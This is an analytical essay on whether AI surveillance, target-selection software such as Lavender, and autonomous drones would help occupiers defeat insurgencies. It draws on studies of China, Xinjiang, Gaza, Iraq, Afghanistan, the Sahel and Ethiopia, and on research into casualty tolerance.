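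In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by AI and all coordinated by a more powerful AI. They could defeat any army and then suppress dissent by "following around every citizen". Another AI could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who never say so openly. Amodei adds that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but machines would remove that limit. He thinks a country without comparable AI could not defend itself.

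Amodei is describing future technology, mostly as governments might use it on their own citizens, but his argument applies just as well to an occupier. Following everyone with drones would be very expensive. In a country of 40 million people, it would take 40 million drones in the air at once. If each flew for half an hour and then charged for an hour, the occupier would need 120 million, about 17 times Ukraine's projected output for 2026. Tracking people with phones and fixed cameras would be much cheaper, and drones would then have to follow only suspects, though the occupier would still have to identify them.

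### Surveillance by states already in control

The best evidence that AI can suppress resistance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and almost 3 million government purchasing contracts. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial recognition firms.

Local governments in China buy more facial recognition after unrest, so comparing places that have more of it with places that have less would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, and the weather does not depend on what the police bought earlier. The researchers could therefore test whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more of the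 technology.

One standard deviation more facial recognition, a typical gap between areas, cut the effect of unrest-prone weather on unrest by about a quarter, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to about a half. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by half, but cameras alone did not reduce it. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools did not reduce it either, which suggests that police use of the technology made the difference. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

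This supports the idea that software can replace patrols, but all the buyers were police forces that already governed the area. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population. Software can identify a face only if someone has already photographed it and recorded the name. The unrest also included a lot of public protest, and protesters are easier to film than insurgents in hiding.

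China has gone much further in Xinjiang, its north-western region, where it has detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines police data with other records, including databases of second-hand cars, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Internal documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The government says the region has had no terrorist attack since 2016.

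Surveillance in Xinjiang relied on people as well as software. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised there in the year from August 2016, or around four per 1,000 inhabitants. That is nearly twice the total number of police per 1,000 people in the United States. The Communist Party also sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Muslim families.

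Israel has controlled the West Bank since 1967 and keeps the population register there. In 2021 The Washington Post reported that Israeli soldiers were photographing Palestinians for an app that used colour codes to show whether to detain someone or let them pass. Amnesty International (2023) described checkpoint cameras in Hebron that scan faces and add new ones to a database. Armed groups still formed in Jenin and Nablus from 2021, and Israel sent soldiers into both cities to fight them. The surveillance may have prevented many attacks, but it did not remove the need for troops.

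The United States tried something similar as an invader. By 2011 it had iris scans, fingerprints and photographs of about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans, The New York Times reported. In April that year, 475 prisoners tunnelled out of a jail in Kandahar. Officials had scanned them all a month earlier, and checkpoints caught about 35 within days. Investigators could also match a fingerprint on a bomb to a name. But an iris scan does not show whether a farmer supports the Taliban, and someone had to take each scan in person.

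An invader might inherit records from the government it overthrows. Iraq's electoral rolls in 2005 came from Saddam Hussein's food ration lists. Phone companies and digital identity schemes now hold far more data, even in poor countries. But these records can change hands again. When the Afghan government fell in 2021, the Taliban captured some of the Americans' biometric scanners.

### Two thousand insurgents among a million adults

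Recognising a person is easier than working out which side they are on. Because insurgents are usually a tiny share of the population, even very accurate software will flag many innocent people.

Suppose a territory has 1 million adults, of whom 2,000 are insurgents. The software catches 99% of the insurgents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,980 insurgents and 9,980 of the other 998,000 adults, so about five out of six people on the list are innocent.

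| Others wrongly flagged | Insurgents on the list | Innocent people on the list | Share of the list who are insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 9,980 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1,980 | 998 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 1,980 | 100 | 95% |

Even if surveillance wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, a third of the people on its list would be innocent. Catching the last 1% of insurgents would barely change that share, so the intervener should care much more about false alarms than about missed insurgents.

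A second test with the same accuracy would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 9,980 to about 100, and still flag 1,960 insurgents, if its mistakes were completely independent of the first test's. But two programs trained on the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes. Both would probably flag a man who calls his brother, a Taliban commander, every week. A neighbour who knew the family would provide independent evidence, so informers would still be useful even if software drew up the list.

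The intervener would also struggle to learn its error rate, because that requires knowing who the insurgents are. An army could check a sample by arresting and questioning people, but this takes staff and reveals little about people the army has already killed.

### Target lists in Gaza

The war in Gaza is the best-documented case of an army using AI to decide whom to attack. Autonomous weapons that hunted individual people would need something like the Israeli military's Lavender system. Lavender does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it is not itself a weapon and people approve the strikes.

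In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, legal researcher Woodcock and computer scientist Rehak (2026) say the Lavender software gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It compares data on people's phones, movements, payments and family ties with patterns found among confirmed militants. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target, so they can lengthen the list by lowering it.

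In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reports six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the army used the system. They said that in the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely. According to Ynetnews, the army had approved it after checking a random sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

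If the 10% error rate is right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants by the army's own definition. Gaza has roughly 1.1 million adults, so the system would have wrongly flagged about 0.35% of those who were not militants. It achieved 90% accuracy only because Hamas and Islamic Jihad had tens of thousands of members in a small territory. In the smaller insurgency in the example above, with 1 million adults, the same rate of false alarms would mean that nearly two thirds of the people on the list were innocent.

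The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and that it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the military updated in October 2026, says that being in the database is not enough to make anyone a target. It says an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm before ordering the strike.

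Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The dispute over human checks is harder to settle because the military describes its rules, while Abraham's unnamed officers describe what they did, and both accounts could be accurate. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

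The number of strikes isn't proof of hasty checking either. The army said it hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about three times the daily rate of the 2014 war. That is about 430 a day, and 110 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have spent two hours on each. The claim that the checks were hasty therefore depends on the officers' testimony.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, argues that AI mattered because it removed a shortage of targets. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By February 2026, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Ben Daniel believes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. That seems too strong, since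 Russia flattened Grozny without it, but AI could have made it much easier to justify each strike separately.

Misidentified targets were probably a small part of the civilian toll. Officers told Abraham that the army often bombed suspects at home at night, and that early in the war it allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. The military denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Suppose ten strikes each kill the target and five civilians, and one target is a civilian mistaken for a militant. The strikes kill nine militants and 51 civilians. With perfect identification, they would kill ten militants and 50 civilians. Using smaller weapons, or waiting until suspects left home, would save far more people than better identification software.

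Israel also had advantages that a distant invader would lack. It had watched Gaza for decades, and Human Rights Watch says the tools apparently use data collected before the war. War makes such data less reliable. Frequently changing phones or addresses can raise a person's score, according to a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, but families under bombardment do both. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign that the army corrected the software while using it.

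Even with all this information, Israel did not eliminate Hamas. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas still had thousands of fighters and quickly took back control of areas that Israeli troops had left.

### What mistakes do to an insurgency

Killing the wrong people can strengthen an insurgency, because their relatives and neighbours may join it or stop helping the army. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro (2012) compared violence across Iraq's districts week by week from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. But attacks did not rise after coalition killings in mixed areas, or fall after killings by insurgents in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

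Condra and Shapiro think harming civilians hurts the side responsible mainly because angry residents stop telling it what they know. If so, an intervener with good enough surveillance would avoid much of this damage because it would not depend on residents for information, though it would still face the people who joined the insurgents out of anger.

Vietnam is a closer parallel to automated targeting. American computers combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Hamlets with worse grades received more bombing. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018) compared hamlets just above and just below the rounding points. These were almost identical, so any later difference was probably due to the bombing. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

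Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two American commands. The Army relied on overwhelming firepower on its side, while the Marines put more effort into living among villagers and winning them over. The Army's side probably had more insurgent attacks, and people there thought worse of the Americans.

By contrast, Lyall's study of Chechnya found that attacks fell in villages that Russia shelled. Russian gunners often fired roughly at random, sometimes while drunk, so these villages were probably not especially troublesome to begin with. Shelling may have frightened residents into asking fighters to leave, or disrupted the fighters' supplies. But Russia had tens of thousands of troops among about a million Chechens, and the study measured attacks over only a few months, so it doesn't show that random shelling wins wars.

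In the example of 1 million adults, an intervener that killed everyone on the first list would kill 1,980 insurgents and 9,980 innocent people. The insurgency would replace its losses if every five innocent deaths produced one recruit. If 0.1% of innocent people were wrongly flagged, each innocent death would have to produce two recruits.

Better accuracy also gives fewer people a personal reason to be angry. If the software wrongly flags 1% of adults at random, someone who knows 150 adults has a 78% chance of knowing at least one victim. At 0.1%, the chance is 14%.

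Recruitment can keep up with very heavy losses. In January 2025 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. Gaza is an extreme case because of the scale of the killing, so a more accurate and restrained campaign would probably produce fewer recruits.

### An intervener that does not mind mistakes

Some interveners would not care how many innocent people they killed or detained, as long as resistance stopped. Even a list made up mostly of innocent people could help them. In the first example, joining the insurgents raises an adult's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%, which gives anyone who wants to stay safe a very strong reason not to join.

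The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that violence deters people when they can avoid it by complying, and tends to backfire when they can't. In autumn 1941 German commanders in Serbia ordered their troops to shoot 100 hostages for every German soldier killed, so staying out of the resistance gave people little protection. The uprising in Serbia collapsed that winter, but the Partisans regrouped in Bosnia and had several hundred thousand fighters by the end of the war.

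The Soviet Union did better, by its own standards, against nationalist insurgents in western Ukraine after 1944. By Soviet figures, it killed about 150,000 people, arrested more than 130,000 and deported about 200,000. The insurgency was over by the early 1950s. The Soviets also had village informers, local militias and a permanent administration. A future occupier might use surveillance to replace some of the informers, and machines to do most of the killing and guarding.

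In October 1989, East German security forces stood aside while about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the government collapsed within weeks. Machines could not have refused an order to shoot. Amodei's argument is strongest in cases like this, where a government needs its own citizens to repress their neighbours.

Foreign soldiers are less likely than domestic ones to side with the population, so an occupier would gain less from obedient machines than a government would at home. But it would still gain something. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors and had the survivors flown out. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who heard about the massacre from others, wrote letters to Congress and the Pentagon that led to an investigation. If machines carried out a massacre,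 there might be nobody to step in as Thompson did, and fewer people who could expose it. But machines would not massacre villagers out of rage or fear.

Local police and soldiers are the most likely to desert an occupier, as most of Mosul's police did in 2004. Machines would remove that risk, which is probably their biggest advantage for a brutal occupier. But such an occupier would first have to register the population, put cameras in the towns and learn who the first few hundred insurgents were. The Soviet Union, China and Israel did that work with large numbers of people over years or decades. An invader would have to do it while the insurgents were already fighting.

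## How do insurgents adapt to machines?

Software that picks out insurgents will keep working only while they behave in the ways it was built to recognize. Fighters notice what gets their friends killed and stop doing it, and the army then has to improve its machines. Either side's advantage therefore shrinks over time, and much depends on who adapts faster.

Suppose a new machine kills or captures 100 insurgents in its first month, and the movement recruits 50 people a month. If the insurgents' precautions reduce the machine's effect by 20% each month, it removes 80, 64, 51 and then 41 people in the following months, so the movement starts growing again after four months. If the army restored the machine's original effect with an improvement every four months, it would remove 74 people a month on average, and the movement would shrink. But if the insurgents halved the machine's effect each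 month, the average would be 47, and the movement would grow despite the same improvements.

Autonomous weapons could help an army adapt faster, because it can send new software to every machine overnight. Insurgents have to learn from their losses and pass on each lesson, often without phones.

### Hiding

Osama bin Laden lived for more than five years in a large house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, with no telephone or internet connection, and sent his messages by courier. In letters that American forces found there after killing him, he urged followers to leave Waziristan, the tribal region where most of the drone strikes fell. The CIA eventually traced a courier to the house, and its analysts thought it suspicious that such an expensive building had no phone line. An automated system could search a whole country for homes with no phone or internet connection, so avoiding electronics may protect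 people less, at least where everyone else has a phone.

Hiding worked better in the Afghan countryside, where many people had no phone. The Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, evaded the Americans until he died in 2013, and the movement hid his death for two more years. From 2008 the Taliban also threatened to blow up phone masts unless the companies switched them off at night, and companies across much of southern Afghanistan complied. This made phones harder to track and stopped villagers from calling in tips after dark.

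The Taliban survived heavy bombing by hiding. American aircraft released 7,423 bombs and missiles in Afghanistan in 2019, the most in at least a decade, and the Taliban took Kabul two years later. But leaders who can't phone or meet their commanders while in hiding have less control over them, which is how Mir and Moore explain much of the drones' effect in Pakistan. An intervener whose machines never left might be content to keep insurgents in hiding indefinitely.

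Insurgents can also move to places where the intervener will not strike. Senior Taliban leaders lived in and around the Pakistani city of Quetta, outside the tribal areas where almost all American drone strikes in Pakistan fell. American leaders were reluctant to bomb a large city in a country whose help they needed, and autonomous weapons would not have made that decision easier.

### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

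Roadside bombs killed at least half of the Americans who died in combat in Iraq. In 2006 the Pentagon created an agency to defeat them, and by 2011 Congress had given it more than $18 billion. The United States also spent about $45 billion on more than 20,000 heavily armoured trucks, called MRAPs, for Iraq and Afghanistan. The agency put the average price of a bomb at $265 in 2009. A million bombs at that price would have cost less than half a percent of what the agency and the trucks cost together.

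Each American measure worked until the insurgents found a way around it. When the army jammed radio signals, they switched to bombs that did not need radio, and when it added armour, they used more powerful bombs, some supplied by Iran. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs, heavy trucks built to withstand mines, saved no more lives than armoured vehicles costing about a third as much. Defence officials credited the trucks with saving thousands of lives. American deaths in Iraq fell from about 900 in 2007 to about 310 in 2008, but Sunni tribes changed sides as the trucks were arriving, so it is hard to say how much the trucks contributed.

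The price of the bombs makes the intervener's position look more hopeless than it was. In 2006 American officials estimated that the Iraqi insurgency raised $70 million to $200 million a year. The United States was spending around $100 billion a year on the war, 500 to 1,400 times as much. It could afford to spend hundreds of dollars for every dollar the insurgents spent, as long as voters thought the war was worth it.

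The bombs put pressure on Washington mainly because they killed soldiers. If they had destroyed 10,000 robots worth $20,000 each instead, the loss would have been $200 million, less than one day of American war spending at the time. A rich intervener with autonomous machines would therefore have much less to fear from one of the most effective weapons insurgents have had.

Poorer armies are less able to withstand such losses. Mali's army relies heavily on aircraft. After it lost a second helicopter in two weeks, ACLED, an organisation that records conflict events, judged that the losses were probably becoming harder to absorb.

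### Insurgents with drones

During the battle for Mosul, from October 2016 to July 2017, the Islamic State used small shop-bought drones to drop grenades on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, said the offensive nearly stopped on a day when about 70 drones were in the air. Coalition jets controlled the higher airspace, but the soldiers below could only shoot at the drones with small arms. The advantage lasted a few months. The coalition brought in jammers and bombed drone workshops, Iraqi forces began dropping grenades from drones themselves, and the Islamic State lost the city.

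Many more armed groups have drones now. According to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025), 469 non-state armed groups, including gangs, militias and drug cartels, had used drones in an attack at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. More than 90% of the attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Horsey, Ellis and colleagues' *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025), but they can spread quickly elsewhere. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

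In Mali, insurgents with drones are fighting an outside power. Russia has about 2,500 troops there, in a force called Africa Corps, supporting the military government against two allied movements, al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group. JNIM's first drone attack, in September 2023, dropped two bombs that failed to explode. By mid-November 2026 JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks and the two movements together had carried out 235, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026 the two movements attacked together across the country, seized several towns and killed the defence minister at his home near the capital.

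Africa Corps responded with more machines. Air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16, and recorded deaths from just under 25 a week to more than 60. Russian and Malian forces have retaken some of the lost territory. *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Conflict Insights Group, the research organisation that produced these figures, expects the civilian deaths to help the insurgents recruit. The insurgents have kept attacking. On 28 September they used drones to open an ambush on a convoy and killed at least four Russians, according to *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026).

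The insurgents' drones have faced few defences. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) examined 245 drone incidents in seven West and Central African countries and found that defenders had used counter-drone equipment in only ten. In its simulation, a good set of defences cut expected losses by 48% to 89%, depending on the type of site. The simulated defences stopped about 90% of ordinary drones, but only 51% of a type that cannot be jammed, which the FLA already has.

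Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups are probably short of drones, not skill. JNIM has shown no new capability for more than a year and prefers methods that let it reuse drones. Even if each of the 235 attacks had used ten drones, which is probably far too many, the two movements would have used 2,350 in three years, about as many as Ukraine uses in six hours.

### How the skills spread

The FLA learned from Ukrainians, who wanted to hurt Russia wherever they could. Its spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained its fighters for 30 days outside Mali in 2023. The group carried out its first drone attack about ten months later. In September 2026 CNN reported that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists were training the group and helping run its operations, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Ukraine's government denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

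*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) explains that anyone can download software, but using a weapon under fire and getting past an enemy's defences takes practical knowledge that people mostly acquire in war zones. This knowledge spreads when fighters travel to a war to learn, or when a state sends equipment and instructors to a group it favours. Ukraine, for example, reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. This help probably played only a modest part in the group's victory.

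Kempkey and colleagues judge that such transfers probably make attacks more likely to succeed, but are unlikely to make groups attempt more of them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, so they are cautious about attributing the rise to that training.

So far the wars have spread human skill, not AI. Autonomy could change that, because a group with software that flies and aims would need fewer trained pilots, and copying a program is easier than running a 30-day course. Even with human teachers, the lag between one Sahelian group adopting a capability and the next has fallen to as little as two months, Lyammouri and Milnes found. An intervener that sends thousands of machines into a country will also lose some of them intact. Kempkey and colleagues cite analysts who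 warn that Iran could copy captured American drones, as the United States copied the Shahed, and pass the improvements to the Houthis.

### Striking elsewhere

Insurgents who can't hurt the machines can attack whatever keeps them running. A US Army study found that in 2007 American forces in Afghanistan suffered about one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys. Robots could drive the lorries, but they would need fuel or electricity too, and insurgents can still cut off the supplies. From September 2025 JNIM attacked tankers bringing fuel to Bamako, Mali's capital, and the shortage led the government to close the country's schools for two weeks.

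Local partners are often easier targets than the intervener's own forces. In January 2019 Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, said that more than 45,000 members of his security forces had died since he took office in September 2014, compared with about 72 foreign troops. The Americans had mostly withdrawn to bases and aircraft by then, and the Taliban concentrated on the Afghans who still held the checkpoints. Gartzke predicted this kind of shift. If robots replaced those Afghans, insurgents would probably target mechanics, officials and anyone else who worked with the occupier.

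Some groups attack the intervener's home population. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people three days before an election. The opposition won and withdrew Spain's 1,300 troops from Iraq, as it had promised before the attack. Bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, but Britain kept its troops in Iraq for nearly four more years. An attack at home can make voters want to leave, but it can also convince them that the war matters. Drones may make such attacks easier. Paterson and Khalil (2026) find in *The ungoverned sky* that extremists in countries at peace are copying battlefield drone tactics in their plots.

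### Does autonomy favour the weak or the strong?

Military scholars such as T. X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps have argued that autonomous weapons will tend to help the weaker side. *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* (Georgetown Security Studies Review, April 2024) argues that these scholars have not examined the uncertain points closely enough, and compares how autonomy could help each side.

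| Issue | How it could help insurgents | How it could help the intervener |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | States have bases, officials and tanks that software can recognise easily | Drones can watch for smuggling and ambushes |
| Tolerance for error | Insurgents may accept mistakes that a democracy would not | Mistakes matter less in surveillance, where someone can check the result |
| Training data | Useful AI models may be free to download | Reliable performance in combat may need data that only armies have |
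| Parts | Insurgents found ways to make or import roadside bombs | Thousands of good drones are much harder to obtain secretly |
| Countermeasures | If nothing stops drones, foreign troops become very vulnerable | If only large, conspicuous systems work, insurgents can't use them |

The article makes no forecast and warns against reasoning from a single past weapon. In the late nineteenth century, some French strategists expected small, cheap torpedo boats to make Britain's big warships too vulnerable. Navies responded with faster-firing guns, protective nets and the destroyer, a new type of ship that was also small and fast.

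The evidence from the Sahel is partial, but insurgents there clearly have the advantage in targets, since 69% of the incidents in Lyammouri and Milnes's data were attacks on fixed sites such as bases and outposts. The state has the advantage in parts, because the groups get drones by the hundred, not by the hundred thousand. An insurgent group with 1,000 drones has plenty of bases to attack, so each extra drone is valuable, whereas an intervener with a million may run out of insurgents it can find, and most of its extra drones then add little. Autonomy would help the intervener most by finding people, which again requires telling insurgents from civilians.

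### Ethiopia, where drones helped the government

In November 2021 forces from Tigray, a region in northern Ethiopia, advanced to within about 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government attacked their columns and supply lines with drones from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. A Tigrayan commander, Tsadkan Gebretensae, told The New York Times that at one point ten drones were overhead. On 20 December the Tigrayan leaders announced that they were withdrawing to Tigray.

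Drones probably contributed a great deal, but the government had also recruited very large numbers of new fighters, and the Tigrayans were a long way from home, moving like a regular army in the open and along a few roads. Back in Tigray they fought on for almost a year, and they agreed to a peace deal in November 2022 only after a large ground offensive by government and Eritrean troops.

The deal has since collapsed. *Blasts reported in Ethiopian capital hours after government banned drone flights* (Getachew, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Tigrayans had taken their region's main airport, and explosions had shaken Addis Ababa hours after the government banned drone flights there. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reported that a source linked to the Tigrayans' alliance said the alliance had launched several drone strikes on the city. If so, the government had lost its monopoly on drones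 within five years.

### What could widen the gap

Autonomy that works despite jamming is probably the most important development that could help a rich intervener more than insurgents, because jammers are one of the few defences against drones that a small group can afford. Insurgents could use the same software, but an intervener would have better data to train it on and could update it more often.

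Mass production is a second advantage. An intervener that builds millions of drones a year can keep some over every road and replace its losses immediately, while groups like JNIM have to use theirs sparingly. Cheap interceptors would also let it defend its bases without firing expensive missiles at cheap drones.

Governments could also restrict what insurgents can buy. Most small commercial drones come from China, which has banned the export of civilian drones for military use since 2023. Such rules can't stop smugglers from moving a few hundred drones, but they could make it very hard to obtain tens of thousands. Limits on advanced AI chips would be less effective, because a drone can run a small program that somebody else has trained on an ordinary chip. An analyst quoted in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* says that armed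 groups in the Sahel already use AI tools that work offline.

A foreign sponsor can get round all of these restrictions. In Sudan's civil war, networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply drones to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, according to ACLED, cited in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The gap would therefore widen most for insurgents without a sponsor, and Lyall and Wilson found that such insurgents were already easier to defeat.

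## Do interveners lose because of their own casualties?

Insurgents almost never destroy a great power's army. They succeed when it withdraws, so how much autonomous weapons would help an intervener depends on why it withdraws. If the main reason is its own casualties, an army of machines could stay until it won. Hinton's body-bag argument is about starting wars, but it also assumes that rich countries will not tolerate losing their own soldiers.

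### Why strong states give up

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, then lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops there. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack 1975) explains such defeats by what each side has at stake. Insurgents cannot invade France or the United States, so they can only wear down the political ability of such countries to keep sending armies. The war is total for the insurgents, who face occupation, but limited for the intervener, which will survive whatever happens. The war therefore has to compete for money and attention with the intervening government's other goals.

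Mack counts higher taxes, conscription and inflation as costs of war alongside deaths. He argues that battlefield losses matter only when they cause political trouble at home. The battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved about 3% of France's forces in Indochina, and the United States was paying most of the bills, but the defeat left the French government unable to continue the war. Bitter argument at home is also a cost, because it gets in the way of other policies.

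Machines would ease one problem that Mack takes from Mao Zedong. An army is vulnerable everywhere if it spreads out to control territory, but leaves most of the country unguarded if it concentrates. The only solution is to send many more troops, which speeds up the political trouble at home. An intervener with enough robots could spread out without hastening that trouble.

Mack mostly discusses wars that the strong side lost, which makes domestic division look more decisive than it may be. He does mention Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where the Soviet Union cared a great deal about the result and crushed resistance quickly. He doubts that anyone could test the theory statistically, because there are so few cases.

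Gil Merom narrowed the argument to democracies in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), using France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon. He argues that democracies fail because their citizens won't accept the heavy losses among their own soldiers or the brutality toward the other side that winning requires. A critical minority, often educated and well connected, turns the war into a moral argument at home. Autonomous weapons would remove the problem of losses but not the problem of brutality. Mack thought most French opposition to the Algerian war came from its effects on the French, not on Algerians. If Mack was right, autonomous weapons would do far more to keep a democracy fighting than if Merom is right.

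In a review of the book, the economist John Quiggin (2004) adds that very small wars do not have this problem. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983 using spare capacity in its professional forces and won before opposition could form. Robots would probably let a government fight larger wars this way, without asking its citizens for sacrifices.

### How deaths change public support

The political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars in the early 1970s. Support started at about the same level in both wars and fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties, including the wounded, grew tenfold. It fell as much between 100 and 1,000 casualties as between 10,000 and 100,000. By this rule, an army that used machines to avoid nine in ten of its casualties would have about 15 points more support at the same stage of the war. That is a large gain,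 but it would not restore majority support for a war that voters already opposed by a wide margin.

The rule has two weaknesses. Casualties add up as a war goes on, so the war's length would explain the fall in support nearly as well, and autonomous weapons would make wars longer. Tolerance for casualties also varies a lot between wars. Mueller pointed out in 2005 that about half of Americans thought the Iraq war a mistake when around 1,500 Americans had died there, whereas it took nearly 20,000 deaths for as many to say so about Vietnam. Most Americans turned against the 2026 war with Iran after far fewer deaths than in either. If voters tolerate fewer casualties as wars become safer, sparing soldiers helps an intervener less than Mueller's rule implies.

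During the Iraq war, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver argued in *Success Matters* that Americans will accept quite heavy losses under the right conditions. Their tolerance depends mostly on whether they think the war is likely to succeed, and less on whether they think it was right. On this view, voters turn against deaths that seem pointless. If so, public support for an intervention would depend more on whether it was visibly succeeding than on whether robots replaced soldiers.

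It is hard to tell whether expecting success makes people support a war or the reverse, because people who support a war for other reasons, such as loyalty to the president's party, also tend to say that it will succeed. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, told some survey participants the true number of American deaths in Iraq, and this made no real difference to their support for the war. Berinsky thinks most people follow the politicians they already trust, which is similar to Saunders's argument against Caverley.

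Deaths may still have strong effects on the communities that suffer them. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen (2017) found that places which had lost more soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They estimated that Hillary Clinton could have won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if those states had suffered fewer casualties. These places differ from others in many ways that controls cannot fully capture. But if Kriner and Shen are right, casualties can change policy years later, through an election that was mostly about other things.

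### When the aim decides the result

Patricia Sullivan, a political scientist, looks for the cause of failure in the strong state's aims. She studied all 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. She placed each aim on a scale, from those a state can achieve by brute force, such as seizing territory or removing a government, to those that require the target to change its behaviour. This is close to the distinction between force and coercion.

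The great powers failed in 39% of these operations. Sullivan's model, which also accounts for allies and whether the opponent is a state or a guerrilla group, correctly predicted 80% of the outcomes, according to the University of Georgia's *Power play*. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The model gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War.

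| Aim | Average length | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | Under 50% |

These figures come from a 2008 article that the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that Sullivan and Michael Koch later studied 126 interventions and found that fewer than a third of those meant to impose a policy succeeded.

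Losses still matter in Sullivan's theory, because a strong state quits when they outweigh the value of its aim. It can estimate quite well what it will lose in destroying an army, but it can only guess how much suffering an opponent will bear before complying. It therefore often starts wars that turn out to bring greater losses than it will accept. Autonomous weapons would make such a bad guess less harmful to the intervener, since each extra year of war would bring smaller losses, but they would not make the opponent more willing to comply. Leaders might even guess more carelessly as a result, which is the moral hazard that Caverley describes.

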